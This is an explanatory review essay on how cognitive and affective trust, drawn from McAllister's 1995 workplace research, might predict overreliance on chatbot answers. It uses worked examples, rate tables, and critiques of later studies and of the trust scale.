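# Cognitive and Affective Trust as Predictors of Overreliance on Chatbot Answers

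## Two kinds of trust, and what counts as overreliance

Cognitive trust in another person rests on beliefs about their reliability and competence, while affective trust rests on an emotional bond and a sense of being cared for. The organisational psychologist Daniel McAllister set out this distinction for managers and their colleagues in 1995. Researchers now apply it to chatbots because people sometimes accept chatbot answers that are wrong, a problem known as overreliance. The health-policy research organisation KFF (2026) found in a June poll that 29% of US adults use AI tools or chatbots for health information at least monthly, up from about 17% two years earlier.

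Suppose Maria and Tom both take warfarin, a blood thinner, and ask the same chatbot whether they can safely take ibuprofen for a sore back. Combining the two drugs raises the risk of serious bleeding, but the chatbot says yes, and both of them take the ibuprofen. Maria does so because the chatbot has answered dozens of her questions about medicines, and every answer she checked was right. Tom has hardly ever checked an answer. He talks to the chatbot most evenings, its messages mention his daughter by name, and it feels to him like a friend who would not give him bad advice.

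A pharmacist who saw only what Maria and Tom did could not tell their kinds of trust apart, but the difference may still affect what they do next. Maria's trust is based on the chatbot's record. If she learns that it gets one in five questions about drug interactions wrong, her trust should fall, and she has a reason to start looking things up again. The same figure may have little effect on Tom, whose trust was never based on the record. If so, anyone trying to predict who will act on the next wrong answer should ask about the kind of trust as well as the amount. But the kind of trust could also make no difference, because Maria and Tom may both keep following the chatbot when they are in a hurry or the surgery is closed.

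### McAllister's definitions

McAllister (1995), in *Affect- and Cognition-Based Trust as Foundations for Interpersonal Cooperation in Organizations*, defined trust between people as how confident someone is in another's words, actions and decisions, and how willing they are to act on them. Cognition-based trust, or cognitive trust, comes from "good reasons", meaning evidence that the other person is dependable. It needs some knowledge of the person to have a rational basis, but complete knowledge would make trust unnecessary. Affect-based trust, or affective trust, consists of emotional ties. People invest emotionally in the relationship, care about the other's welfare and believe that the other cares in return.

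McAllister's questionnaire measures both kinds of trust with eleven statements about one colleague, which the respondent rates from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). Six statements concern cognitive trust. In one, the respondent sees "no reason to doubt" the colleague's competence and preparation for the job, given their track record. The other five concern affective trust. One says that both people would feel "a sense of loss" if a transfer meant they could no longer work together, and another that the colleague would respond "constructively and caringly" to the respondent's problems. McAllister tried the scale on 194 managers and professionals, and other researchers have since tested and criticised it.

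Maria would presumably agree with the statement about the track record. Tom would agree with the one about loss if the company announced that it was shutting down his chatbot. One person can agree with both, and Maria may be fond of her chatbot too. McAllister treated affective trust as a separate form of trust, not a higher grade of the same thing, so each user gets two scores. Affective trust is also different from the chatbot's warmth, its friendly or caring manner. Warmth is a property of the text, and plenty of users may read warm messages without forming any attachment.

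### Trust, reliance and accuracy

It is easy to confuse what a user feels or believes with what the user does, or either of these with whether the answer was right. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that covered autopilots and ships' navigation systems, Lee and See separate the first two, writing that "trust is an attitude and reliance is a behavior". They define trust as the attitude that an agent (a person or a machine) will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person stands to lose something. They use a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, an operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it, but not have time to switch it on. McAllister's definition of trust includes a willingness to act, so it goes one step further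 in this sequence than theirs, to intention, but it does not include the behaviour itself.

People can also rely on a system without trusting it much. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) notes that a person may have a low opinion of a system and have to rely on it anyway. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) adds that people rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload. For example, someone with a feverish child and no doctor available may follow a chatbot's advice but score low on both of McAllister's scales.

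Trust and reliance therefore need different measures. *Trust and Reliance in XAI* (2022), a paper on AI systems that explain their outputs, recommends questionnaires for trust and observed behaviour for reliance, and warns that using one to stand for the other causes confusion. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that conversation logs contain what users typed next but mostly leave out what they privately believed and what they later decided.

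In *The effect of agent persona on source-clicking, reliance and trust*, Degachi, Niforatos and Kortuem (2026) measured trust and reliance separately. Their 57 participants went through a simulated chatbot conversation about coffee and heart health, in which the researchers had planted a factual error in one of three turns. Participants then answered three true-or-false questions, one per turn. Agreeing with the planted error counted as overreliance, and disagreeing with a correct statement counted as underreliance. A 12-item questionnaire measured trust. The design is limited because each participant saw only one wrong answer, so an individual's overreliance could only be 0% or 100%, and any value in between describes the group.

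Overreliance, like reliance, is a behaviour. Ibrahim and colleagues use the word broadly, to cover both accepting incorrect outputs and handing over decisions that a person ought to make themselves. The narrower sense, accepting a wrong answer, is easier to count. It also keeps overreliance distinct from failing to check, which means not looking for outside confirmation before acting. In this sense, a user who accepts a wrong answer after a careless check has overrelied on it, while a user who receives a right answer and never checks it has not.

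Trust can also match a system's real capabilities well or badly, and Lee and See call this match calibration. Trust that exceeds the capabilities is overtrust. Neither cognitive nor affective trust is well or badly calibrated by definition. Cognitive trust rests on beliefs about competence, and those beliefs may be false. Maria's record may consist of easy questions about headache tablets, which would be weak evidence of the chatbot's competence on warfarin.

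Many users have much less evidence to rely on than Maria. Gulati and Oliver (2026), in *Why do we Trust Chatbots?*, argue that people infer reliability from fluent sentences and quick, confident replies, whether or not the system has shown itself to be reliable. They draw on earlier research and report no new experiment, but some users' comments fit their argument. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a study by Mayerhofer and colleagues in which several participants thought a chatbot more reliable than web search because its answers "sounded reasonable" or "made sense". This belief about reliability counts as cognitive trust, but how reasonable an answer sounds is a poor guide to its accuracy. Gulati and Oliver also describe a halo effect, in which one good trait, such as politeness, leads people to assume competence. A friendly manner might therefore raise cognitive trust without any bond,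 which makes the two kinds of trust harder to distinguish in practice than in theory.

### The two rates

The overreliance rate is the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that a user accepts. The underreliance rate is the share of its right answers that the user rejects. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) studied prompts meant to make people think before they accept AI-assisted writing. Its participants judged five drafts, three of which contained errors. The study counted accepting a flawed draft as overreliance and rejecting a clean one as underreliance.

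A hypothetical chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. User A accepts nearly every answer, while User B is more selective. User C cannot tell right answers from wrong ones and accepts four in five of each at random.

| | User A | User B | User C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 78 | 76 | 64 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 17 | 4 | 16 |
| All answers accepted (of 100) | 95 | 80 | 80 |
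| Overreliance rate | 17/20 = 85% | 4/20 = 20% | 16/20 = 80% |
| Underreliance rate | 2/80 = 2.5% | 4/80 = 5% | 16/80 = 20% |

User B rejects two more right answers than User A but accepts thirteen fewer wrong ones. Users B and C show why the two rates need separate denominators. Both accept 80 answers from a chatbot that is right 80 times, so both look perfectly calibrated if we count only the total accepted, but C accepts four times as many wrong answers as B.

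In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) base their approach on a similar distinction between how often a person follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own judgement and how well they tell good recommendations from bad. They also think the usual definition of overreliance leads to contradictions, as User C shows. Suppose every question has a yes-or-no answer, so that rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one. C then gets 68 answers right (64 accepted and 4 rescued), fewer than the chatbot's 80. C would do better by accepting everything, but this would raise C's overreliance rate to 100%. Guo and colleagues therefore measure overreliance against what a rational person with the same information would do. Their objection applies to treating a high overreliance rate as proof of bad judgement, but not to using the rate simply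 to measure how many errors get through.

Even User A does not overrely by every standard in use. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three criteria that researchers have used to call reliance excessive. One compares acceptance with accuracy, and A overrelies by this criterion because A accepts 95% of answers when only 80% are right. Another counts people as overreliant if they accept wrong answers more readily than right ones. A does not, accepting 85% of wrong answers and 97.5% of right ones. The third depends on what A thought before asking, which the table does not show.

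That missing information matters when comparing studies. Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten look at final decisions, much as the table does, and ten look at whether the AI changed the person's mind. The other two sort outcomes by whether the AI's influence helped or harmed. If the questions are again yes-or-no and A already held 10 of the 17 mistaken views before consulting the chatbot, then the chatbot talked A out of a correct view 7 of the 10 times A began with one, and the figure becomes 70% instead of 85%. Both figures are valid, but a difference like this between two studies may reflect how they calculate overreliance rather than how people behave. Counting only final decisions has one advantage for chatbots, because someone who asks about a drug interaction often has no prior answer to be talked out of.

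We cannot tell from these figures which kind of trust a user has. User A could be Maria, who stopped checking after a long run of good answers, or Tom, who never checked. User B could be deeply attached to the chatbot and still look up every dose. A researcher would have to ask users about their trust, but their answers would not reveal the rates. Raees and Papangelis conclude that ratings of trust and confidence do not necessarily show whether people rely on AI appropriately. Most of the work they reviewed used lay participants and tasks with fixed correct answers, and they did not examine whether separate scores for cognitive and affective trust would show this any better.

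### High stakes

A high-stakes setting is one in which acting on a wrong answer can seriously harm someone's health, money, legal position or safety. In these settings, rejecting a correct answer and acting on a wrong one are rarely equally harmful. *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots* (2025), a study of a chatbot for community health workers, gives the example of a worker who rejects a correct answer and falls back on her training, supervisors and colleagues. Her patient gets the same care as they would have without the chatbot, but if she acts on an incorrect answer, she may give the wrong dose.

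The weights given to the two errors can change what a user should do. Suppose accepting a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one. User A's errors then add up to 172 units of harm (17 × 10 + 2), User B's to 44 and User C's to 176. Accepting everything would do 200 units of harm and rejecting everything 80. User C would therefore do best to ignore the chatbot, whereas accepting every answer was the best choice when the errors counted equally. Rejecting everything becomes better than accepting everything once accepting a wrong answer does more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one, because this chatbot gives four right answers for every wrong one.

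This calculation assumes that the user has an alternative to the chatbot's answer. A patient who dismisses a correct instruction to go to hospital at once may come to more harm than one who takes an unnecessary tablet. *The Decision to Verify* warns that underreliance can be as harmful as overreliance.

Knowing the kind of trust would improve a prediction of the overreliance rate if users with equally strong trust accepted different shares of the same wrong answers depending on whether their trust was mostly cognitive or mostly affective. The comparison must also include the underreliance rate. If affective trust simply makes people accept answers more often, they will accept more wrong answers and reject fewer right ones, so their overreliance will rise even though they are no worse at spotting mistakes.

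## Evidence from workplaces: the 1995 study and later tests of it

Most of the evidence on cognitive and affective trust comes from workplaces, where researchers ask employees about their colleagues and managers. This evidence can show whether employees' answers divide into two kinds of trust and whether the two kinds go with different behaviour. It bears less directly on overreliance, because the researchers measured things like helpfulness, job performance and willingness to delegate, not whether anyone accepted a wrong answer.

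### How McAllister ran the survey

McAllister recruited managers and professionals through an executive MBA programme in southern California. He contacted 197 students and alumni, and 80 agreed to take part. Each of them listed a few colleagues they worked well with and a few they worked less well with, then picked one from each list to join the study. Without the second list, people would probably have nominated only colleagues they trusted. Of the 240 people in these groups of three, 194 returned the questionnaires.

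Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla formed one group. Ann rated her trust in Ben, Ben rated his trust in Carla, and Carla rated hers in Ann. Ben also described his work with Ann, including how often they interacted, how much he helped her and how reliably he did his job. Someone who knew the work of all three, usually a superior, rated their performance. McAllister collected 175 complete pairs like Ann and Ben this way. Because Ann reported the trust and Ben reported the help, a link between trust and help could not come merely from one person's mood or style of answering.

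However, McAllister surveyed people only once, so he could not tell whether Ben's help caused Ann's trust or resulted from it. He also warned that almost three-quarters of the participants were highly educated men, and that relationships between other people might work differently.

The trust scale began as a list of 48 statements. Eleven scholars sorted them into cognitive, affective, both or neither, and McAllister kept 20 that they found unambiguous. He cut these to eleven after a trial with business students. On the seven-point scale, managers averaged 5.43 for cognitive trust and 4.71 for affective trust. Affective trust was still common. About half of the managers agreed, at least to some extent, that they and the colleague had both made considerable emotional investments in working together.

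The two scores correlated at .63, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Managers who thought a colleague was competent tended to feel close to that colleague too, though with many exceptions. McAllister also treated the two kinds of trust as one by fixing the correlation between them at 1 in his statistical model. The model then fitted the answers significantly worse, which is evidence that the eleven statements measure two things.

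### What went with each kind of trust

Ann tended to have more affective trust in Ben if he dealt with her often and if he gave her friendly help, such as listening to her worries or taking a personal interest in her. Each of these correlated with affective trust at .39. Practical help, such as covering for her when she was away, correlated less strongly, at .22, and this link was no longer significant once the model included the other two.

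McAllister was less successful at explaining cognitive trust. He expected it to be higher for colleagues who did their jobs reliably, had better credentials or shared the manager's ethnic background, but none of these predicted it. Its correlation with reliable performance was only .06.

That result is less surprising because reliable performance was measured by the colleague's own account rather than an independent record of their work. Colleagues rated themselves 6.22 out of 7 on average, with little variation, so their answers could hardly distinguish good workers from poor ones. The superiors' ratings varied about twice as much and correlated with cognitive trust at .40, compared with .18 for affective trust.

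The figure of .40 is some evidence that cognitive trust follows competence, but it may also reflect reputation, which McAllister suggested shapes what managers think of a colleague. Two of his six cognitive statements are about what other people at work think of the colleague, and a superior may have heard the same opinions. If an office wrongly believes that Ben is careful, Ann and their superior may both rate him highly.

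The two kinds of trust were also associated with different behaviour towards the colleague. Managers with more affective trust were more likely to say that they noticed when the colleague was having difficulties (a correlation of .31, against .01 for cognitive trust). Affective trust also correlated more strongly than cognitive trust with giving the colleague friendly help (.71 against .43) and practical help (.48 against .19).

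In an exploratory analysis that held affective trust constant, managers with more cognitive trust in a colleague gave less of both kinds of help. McAllister suggested that a competent colleague may not need help. He asked for further studies before anyone relied on this result, and caution seems right because the two trust scores overlap so much that their effects are hard to separate.

The correlation of .71 probably overstates the effect of affective trust on friendly help, because managers supplied both scores and the statements used to measure them are similar. One affective trust statement is about being able to talk to the colleague about difficulties at work, and one helping statement is about listening to the colleague's problems. A larger limitation for the question of overreliance is that all of these outcomes concern what managers did for a colleague, and McAllister did not measure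 whether they took the colleague's advice.

Clients of a financial adviser are closer to someone asking a chatbot about money. In *Cognitive and affective trust in service relationships*, Johnson and Grayson surveyed 349 customers of a British firm of advisers. They measured cognitive and affective trust separately and compared how far each depended on the adviser's expertise, the performance of the products, the firm's reputation, the customer's satisfaction and the similarity between adviser and customer. They studied where trust comes from, not whether trusting customers follow bad advice.

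### The untested hypothesis about monitoring

McAllister planned to study something close to checking. He reasoned that people who cannot count on a colleague have to protect themselves, for example by monitoring the colleague's work or keeping a backup plan. He therefore predicted that managers with high cognitive trust would show little monitoring for the sake of control and little of what he called defensive behaviour. He made no such prediction for affective trust.

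McAllister's questionnaire had six statements about monitoring and defensive behaviour. Managers who scored high on these usually scored low on cognitive trust (r = −.85), and his model fitted the data just as well when he treated the two as exact opposites. He concluded that he could not distinguish monitoring and defensive behaviour from a lack of cognitive trust, so he dropped the measure and left his hypotheses about monitoring untested.

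Much of the −.85 could come from the wording of the statements, so it may not be very strong support for the prediction. One of the monitoring statements describes the colleague as "not the sort of coworker I need to monitor closely". A manager who agrees with this is giving an opinion of the colleague rather than reporting how often they check the colleague's work. One of the cognitive trust statements is also about monitoring, specifically whether people would monitor the colleague more closely if they knew more about them. The same manager also responded to both sets of statements in the same survey.

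Actual checking could easily differ from these opinions. Ann may think Ben's figures need no monitoring but still check them because company rules require a second signature. Or she may distrust his figures but forward them unread late on a Friday. Testing the prediction would require counting how often managers checked and comparing those counts with their trust scores, which the 1995 data do not allow.

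### Whether the affective scale measures feelings

McAllister's scale became the standard one. *A Critical Review of the Conceptualization, Operationalization, and Empirical Literature* (Legood, van der Werff and colleagues, 2022) covers 184 studies that measured at least one of the two kinds of trust, and 86% of them used McAllister's scale, a version of it, or some of its statements alongside others. Legood and colleagues nonetheless advise researchers to stop using it, mainly because of their findings about its affective half.

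Thirty-one specialists in organisational behaviour and psychology sorted statements from five trust scales as cognitive, affective or other. Their ratings matched McAllister's label 74% of the time for his cognitive statements, but only 43% of the time for his affective ones.

| Affective trust statement (shortened) | Affective | Cognitive | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both would feel a loss if one transferred | 25 | 4 | 2 |
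| Both can share ideas, feelings and hopes | 16 | 5 | 10 |
| Both have made emotional investments | 14 | 7 | 10 |
| Colleague would respond helpfully and with care | 9 | 13 | 9 |
| Can talk freely about difficulties at work | 3 | 7 | 21 |

Only the statement about loss got a large majority. Legood and colleagues argue that most of the other statements record beliefs about the relationship. Someone can predict that a colleague will respond with care without feeling much at the time. On this reading, the cognitive scale measures beliefs about the person, the affective scale measures mainly beliefs about the relationship, and neither measures much emotion or mood.

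The ratings depend on how affect is defined, though. The specialists worked from definitions used in research on attitudes, and Legood and colleagues define affect as emotion and mood. They would reserve the term affect-based trust for cases in which a feeling makes someone more trusting, as when a person in a good mood trusts a stranger more readily. McAllister meant a lasting bond of mutual care. Such a bond includes beliefs about the other person, so his scale may still measure what he intended, despite its low rating under the narrower definition. But that rating does show that a high score on the scale is poor evidence of strong feelings.

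In the warfarin example, Tom trusts the chatbot partly because he believes a friend would not give him bad advice. If affective trust consists largely of beliefs like this one, evidence could change it, but perhaps not the evidence that would change Maria's mind, such as a figure for errors about drug interactions, which concerns competence. Tom might be more affected by learning that the messages about his daughter came from an automatic reminder.

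### Whether two scores are better than one

Even if the labels are wrong, the two halves of the scale might still measure different things. Legood and colleagues combined 106 studies that had measured both kinds of trust. The two correlated at .77 when employees rated a leader and .69 when they rated co-workers. These figures are corrected for measurement error, such as careless or inconsistent answers, which makes correlations look weaker than they are. The uncorrected figures are .67 and .59, and McAllister's .63 falls between them.

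Legood and colleagues then compared how strongly each kind of trust correlated with nine other things that researchers often measure, and found no significant difference for any of them. These are four of the nine, again with the correction:

| | Affective trust | Cognitive trust |
|---|---|---|
| Performance of assigned work | .25 | .22 |
| Helping beyond the job | .39 | .27 |
| Team performance | .41 | .52 |
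| Sharing knowledge | .52 | .44 |

Individual studies had often reported a difference, but some found that only affective trust was related to performance and others that only cognitive trust was. One would expect such contradictions if the two scores were nearly interchangeable and chance decided which was more strongly related to performance.

The method may have hidden some real differences. Legood and colleagues counted two correlations as different only if their 95% confidence intervals (the ranges of values reasonably compatible with the data) did not overlap. This rule is strict because two intervals can overlap slightly even when the difference between the correlations is statistically significant. For helping beyond the job, the uncorrected correlations are .34 for affective trust (interval .27 to .41) and .23 for cognitive trust (.17 to .30). The difference is .11, with a standard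 error of roughly .05 estimated from the intervals, which would normally count as significant. One such result in nine comparisons could be chance, but it agrees with McAllister's finding that affective trust is more closely related to helping.

A few researchers have tested directly whether a single trust score is enough. Legood and colleagues cite two studies of trust in leaders and one of trust in professional contacts, all using versions of McAllister's scale, in which a model with two kinds of trust fitted better than a model with one. In Webber's study of teams, one kind of trust was enough to explain members' answers three weeks after the teams formed, but two fitted better five weeks later. Legood and colleagues accept that such results show that the statements measure more than one thing. They object that a better fit does not show what the two things are, because beliefs about a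 person and beliefs about a relationship would also produce two scores.

Webber's study is also relevant to which kind of trust comes first. McAllister thought that people need some confidence in a colleague's reliability before they invest emotionally, because otherwise they may take the colleague's kindness for flattery. The higher average for cognitive trust and the correlation of .63 are consistent with this order, but also with the opposite one, which he could not test with his data. Legood and colleagues found eight papers that tried to establish the order. Most supported McAllister's view, including Webber's, in which affective trust became distinct only after team members had had time to help each other. However, Olekalns and Smith found in an experiment that when MBA students took part in a simulated negotiation, affective trust formed quickly while cognitive trust built up step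 by step. They measured trust differently, so the disagreement may be partly about what counts as affective.

McAllister also expected mature affective trust to survive evidence that a colleague was unreliable. People convinced that a colleague cares about them may explain away the colleague's lapses, and their trust may no longer depend on the good record it began with. He based this prediction on research on close relationships and emotion. He could not test it because he surveyed people only once, and a test would require following the same people before and after a lapse.

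Legood and colleagues conclude that trust is a single willingness to be vulnerable to someone, and that this willingness can have several sources. If so, behaviour depends on how much a person trusts, and Maria and Tom would act alike if their trust were equally strong, even though they came by it differently. If there are two kinds of trust instead, some behaviour should depend much more on one than on the other.

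### Relying on a colleague and confiding in one

Gill, Vreeker-Williamson and colleagues (2024) looked for such a difference in *Effects of Cognition-based and Affect-based Trust Attitudes on Trust Intentions*. In three experiments, they varied the two kinds of trust separately, so that some participants had a competent colleague they weren't close to, and others had a close colleague who wasn't competent. Participants then considered ten situations. In five, they decided whether to rely on the colleague, for example by letting him give a presentation in their place. In the other five, they decided whether to confide in him, for example about trouble at home that was affecting their work.

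In the first two experiments, students (224 and 238 after exclusions) read about invented colleagues. The first described Peter, a junior consultant who had either an A or a C average and completed his work either effectively or poorly. Students were also told either that they liked him and that he really listened, or that neither was true. The second experiment was similar but worded differently. In the third, 354 full-time workers wrote about a real colleague who fitted the description they received, and answered the questions with that person in mind.

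The table gives average willingness, on a scale up to 9 in the first experiment and up to 5 in the others.

| | Rely: 1st | Rely: 2nd | Rely: 3rd | Confide: 1st | Confide: 2nd | Confide: 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and close | 6.34 | 4.21 | 4.62 | 6.05 | 3.75 | 4.12 |
| Competent, not close | 5.56 | 3.37 | 3.64 | 4.12 | 2.88 | 2.13 |
| Close, not competent | 5.30 | 3.38 | 2.70 | 5.80 | 3.46 | 3.47 |
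| Neither | 4.70 | 2.77 | 2.23 | 4.13 | 2.70 | 1.83 |

Confiding depended mostly on closeness. In all three experiments, participants were more willing to confide in a close colleague who was bad at the job than in a competent one they had no bond with. Competence made no difference to confiding in the first experiment and only a small difference in the other two. This is hard to explain if trust is a single quantity, because participants would have to trust the competent colleague less than the close one to explain the results on confiding, but at least as much to explain the results on relying.

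In the first two experiments, either kind of trust could substitute for the other when participants decided whether to rely on a colleague. The differences between the competent colleague and the close one were small and not significant. In the third experiment, participants thought of real colleagues and were clearly more willing to rely on the competent one (3.64 against 2.70). Gill and colleagues suggest that thinking of an actual person made the consequences of shoddy work more vivid, and that the third experiment may therefore be closer to real life. They still conclude that affective trust can mostly substitute for cognitive trust when people decide whether to rely on someone. The third experiment is evidence against this, and it deserves more weight than the first two because reading a paragraph about a stranger can hardly create an emotional bond.

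The descriptions in the first two experiments also mixed the two kinds of trust. The likeable Peter offered constructive advice, which a reader could take as a sign of ability. Participants who read about a close colleague did rate him higher on McAllister's cognitive scale, so they may have been willing to rely on him partly because they thought he was competent. In the second experiment, participants in the close condition read that they felt comfortable sharing their ideas with the colleague, which partly answers a question about confiding in him. The third experiment avoided that wording and found an even larger effect of closeness on confiding. But describing a close colleague still raised cognitive trust, describing a competent one still raised affective trust, and the two scores correlated at .60.

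The experiments have two further limits as evidence about reliance. Participants only reported what they would be willing to do, and choosing badly had no consequences for them. Also, the situations about relying concerned work, while most of those about confiding concerned private life. Gill and colleagues acknowledge that this difference might account for some of the contrast in results, since people may prefer to discuss private matters with friends.

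In the third experiment, 79 participants described a colleague they cared about but considered incompetent, so affection can coexist with a low opinion of someone's work. Their average willingness to rely on that colleague was 2.70, below the midpoint of the scale. Affective trust might therefore survive evidence of error, as McAllister expected, even as reliance falls.

These participants knew that their colleague was careless and ill-prepared, because the instructions told them to choose someone like that. Tom has hardly any evidence about his chatbot's competence, rather than a low opinion of it. None of the three experiments included a colleague whose competence was unknown.

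## Theory: what the distinction predicts for chatbots, and where the analogy breaks

People who start using a chatbot often know little about its competence, and the workplace experiments did not cover that case. McAllister's theory still has implications for how they should behave. Whether those implications hold depends on how closely a chatbot resembles a colleague. Researchers have faced a version of that question since they first applied the two kinds of trust to machines.

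### How the distinction reached technology

The distinction comes from sociology. Lewis and Weigert (1985), in *Trust as a Social Reality*, argued that everyday trust mixes reasons with feelings. They called trust cognitive when reasons predominate and emotional when feelings do. In their account, people base trust on reasons and experience but must also go beyond them, because no amount of evidence guarantees what someone will do next. Trust would be only a calculated risk if it involved no feeling, and blind faith if it involved no reasons. Tom has hardly any evidence about his chatbot, so on this account his trust is close to blind faith.

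Lewis and Weigert described relationships between people, in which everyone shares the emotional bond and a betrayal hurts them all. Madsen and Gregor's 2000 questionnaire on trust in computers leaves out this mutual element. Its affective part covers the user's faith in the system and personal attachment to it, while its cognitive part covers beliefs about whether the system is reliable, competent and understandable. Aalto University's *Human Computer trust*, a short guide to the questionnaire, describes the affective components as the strongest indicators of trust, but adds that nobody had yet reported a full validation.

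Lee and See used "affective" in yet another sense, for one of three ways in which people take in information about a machine. On the analytic route, people weigh evidence, such as how often an alarm has been false. On the analogical route, they go by category, rules or reputation, much as people trust engineers because of how the profession trains and regulates them. On the affective route, they react emotionally when the machine meets or violates their expectations. This doesn't require attachment, since a pilot can feel uneasy about an autopilot without ever having been fond of it. Lee and See thought that feelings influence analysis more than the reverse.

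*The Effects of Personalization and Familiarity on Trust and Adoption* (Komiak and Benbasat, 2006) applied the distinction between cognitive and emotional trust to programs that recommend products to online shoppers. Glikson and Woolley (2020) organised their review of research on trust in AI around the same distinction.

By then "affective" or "emotional" trust could mean a mutual bond, a one-sided attachment or simply feeling comfortable with a system. Findings about one may not apply to the others. A shopper may feel comfortable letting a program choose a camera without any sense that it cares about them, so the shopper's behaviour is weak evidence about Tom's.

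### Checking

For chatbots, the equivalent of McAllister's untested hypothesis about monitoring is that the more cognitive trust users have, the less they check.

An example shows why this might happen. Suppose the chatbot tells Maria that she does not need to file a tax return, and a mistake would cost her a £400 penalty. Looking up the rule would reveal any mistake but take fifteen minutes, which she values at £6. If she thinks the chatbot has a 5% chance of being wrong, checking saves her £20 on average (5% of £400), which is more than her time is worth. If she thinks the chance is 1%, checking saves only £4, and she would sensibly skip it. But she is relying on her own estimate, and the true chance may be 10%.

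Lee and See report a similar pattern with industrial automation, which people may monitor less often once they trust it highly. They also cite Moray's argument that imperfect monitoring can best balance effort against the risk of failure. Checking less is therefore a problem only if people trust the system more than its accuracy or the stakes justify.

The prediction would be in doubt if users who thought a chatbot very reliable looked up its answers as often as users who doubted it, given the same stakes and time. Researchers would have to measure trust before the checking takes place, because checking can also build trust. Maria thinks her chatbot is reliable because she checked dozens of its answers, so a survey about past behaviour could find that people who check more also trust more.

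McAllister expected that people with affective trust would also monitor little, but only because they would already have some cognitive trust. This part of his theory would be wrong if users attached to a chatbot checked its answers less than unattached users who thought it equally reliable. This could well happen, since checking a friend's advice can feel disloyal.

### Persistence

McAllister expected affective trust to outlast evidence of error, partly because of Zajonc's observation that affect "often persists after a complete invalidation of its original cognitive basis", and partly because of Holmes and Rempel's work on close relationships. Lewis and Weigert had already similarly hypothesized that contrary evidence does less damage to a relationship the more its emotional content outweighs its cognitive content.

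Affective trust that persists after a mistake leads to more overreliance if it also keeps the user's opinion of the chatbot's competence high, but otherwise it need not. McAllister thought that as affective trust matured, the two kinds of trust could become independent, or affective trust could begin to influence cognitive trust. Suppose Tom learns that the answer about ibuprofen was wrong. If his two kinds of trust have become independent, he stays fond of the chatbot but thinks less of its medical knowledge, and the checking prediction implies that he will look things up more. If his affection keeps his opinion of its competence high, he explains the mistake away and checks no more than before.

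If affective trust fell as much as cognitive trust after users saw the same errors, that would be evidence against the prediction. Slow change alone would not be evidence for it, because trust without attachment can also lag. Lee and See describe how trust in automation declines gradually after a fault and holds up better when reliability starts high and then falls than when it starts low and then improves. A fair test would therefore compare attached and unattached users whose trust was equally strong at the start.

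The bad news would also have to be about competence. Lewis and Weigert expected a betrayal of personal trust to cause outrage and damage the whole relationship. Tom might forgive a wrong answer about a drug but stop using the chatbot if he found out that its maker had taken money to recommend a particular drug.

### Sequence

McAllister's fourth hypothesis, that high cognitive trust goes with high affective trust, rested on his view that cognitive trust comes first. For chatbots, this would mean that users become attached only once they have some cognitive trust. *Models of Interpersonal Trust Development* (Lewicki, Tomlinson and Gillespie, 2006) took his findings as support for this order, although a single survey cannot establish it. The paper also describes a family of theories in which trust begins with a calculation of costs and benefits, grows as people get to know each other, and may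 later include an emotional bond and shared values.

A user who became attached to a chatbot before believing it was at all reliable would contradict the prediction. The prediction is hard to refute if "some" cognitive trust is enough, because anyone who keeps talking to a chatbot presumably expects sensible replies. Researchers could test it by specifying the kind of reliability they mean, such as accuracy about medicines, and asking new users about both kinds of trust from the first day.

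Research on automation has found trust developing in a different order. Muir and Moray found that operators who had read a description of a system's purpose began with a high level of faith in it. Lee and See conclude that people build trust from whatever information reaches them first, rather than in fixed stages. Chatbot users see a friendly greeting before they have any track record to judge. However, the operators' faith was confidence in a machine's purpose, so the finding is stronger evidence against fixed stages in general than against McAllister's claim about emotional bonds.

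### Disclosure

The last prediction rests on experiments by Gill and colleagues, in which closeness mattered more than competence when people decided whether to confide in a coworker. If the same is true of chatbots, users who feel attached to a chatbot should tell it more about private matters than unattached users who are equally confident in its competence. The two groups should differ much less in how readily they act on its advice.

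The prediction would fail if cognitive trust correlated with confiding as strongly as affective trust did, or if affective trust had a larger effect on acting than on confiding. Confiding alone would not be evidence of affection, since someone may tell a chatbot about gambling debts only because no friend or relative will find out.

Komiak and Benbasat's results with shoppers point the other way. Emotional trust accounted for all of cognitive trust's effect on people's intention to let the program choose for them, but only part of its effect on their intention to use the program as an aid to their own decision. In this study, feelings seem to matter most when people hand over the decision, which is close to what a user does in accepting a chatbot's answer unchecked. The study measured intentions about shopping, and emotional trust in a shopping program may be mostly comfort rather than affection,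 but the result is a reason not to assume that affection influences only what people confide.

If the disclosure prediction is right, affective trust will be a poor predictor of overreliance except where it makes users think the chatbot is more competent.

### Where a chatbot differs from a colleague

Three of McAllister's five affective statements describe what both people do or feel, such as sharing hopes or investing emotionally in the relationship. Lewis and Weigert argue that this mutual bond discourages both people from exploiting it for short-term gain, because each would suffer if it broke. Ann can take some reassurance from knowing that Ben would lose a friend by misleading her. A chatbot that misleads Tom has no comparable friendship to lose, so his affection protects him less than Ann's protects her.

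That objection applies to Tom's reasons for trusting, but his behaviour depends on what he feels and believes. People grieve for characters in novels and can love someone who barely knows them. Benbasat and Wang (2005), in *Trust In and Adoption of Online Recommendation Agents*, found that consumers treated shopping programs as social actors and perceived benevolence and integrity in them. One-sided bonds can therefore influence people, but questionnaire items about what "both" user and chatbot feel may miss a user who is strongly attached yet doubts that the chatbot feels anything.

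The lack of symmetry may even give trust a larger role in decisions to delegate to a machine. Lee and See describe an experiment by Lewandowsky and colleagues in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. Some believed another operator would take over and others believed an automatic controller would, although the same controller ran the pump in both cases. When participants thought they were delegating to a person, their willingness to do so depended partly on how trustworthy they thought they themselves appeared. This did not affect those who thought they were delegating to a machine, whose decisions were more closely related to their trust in it.

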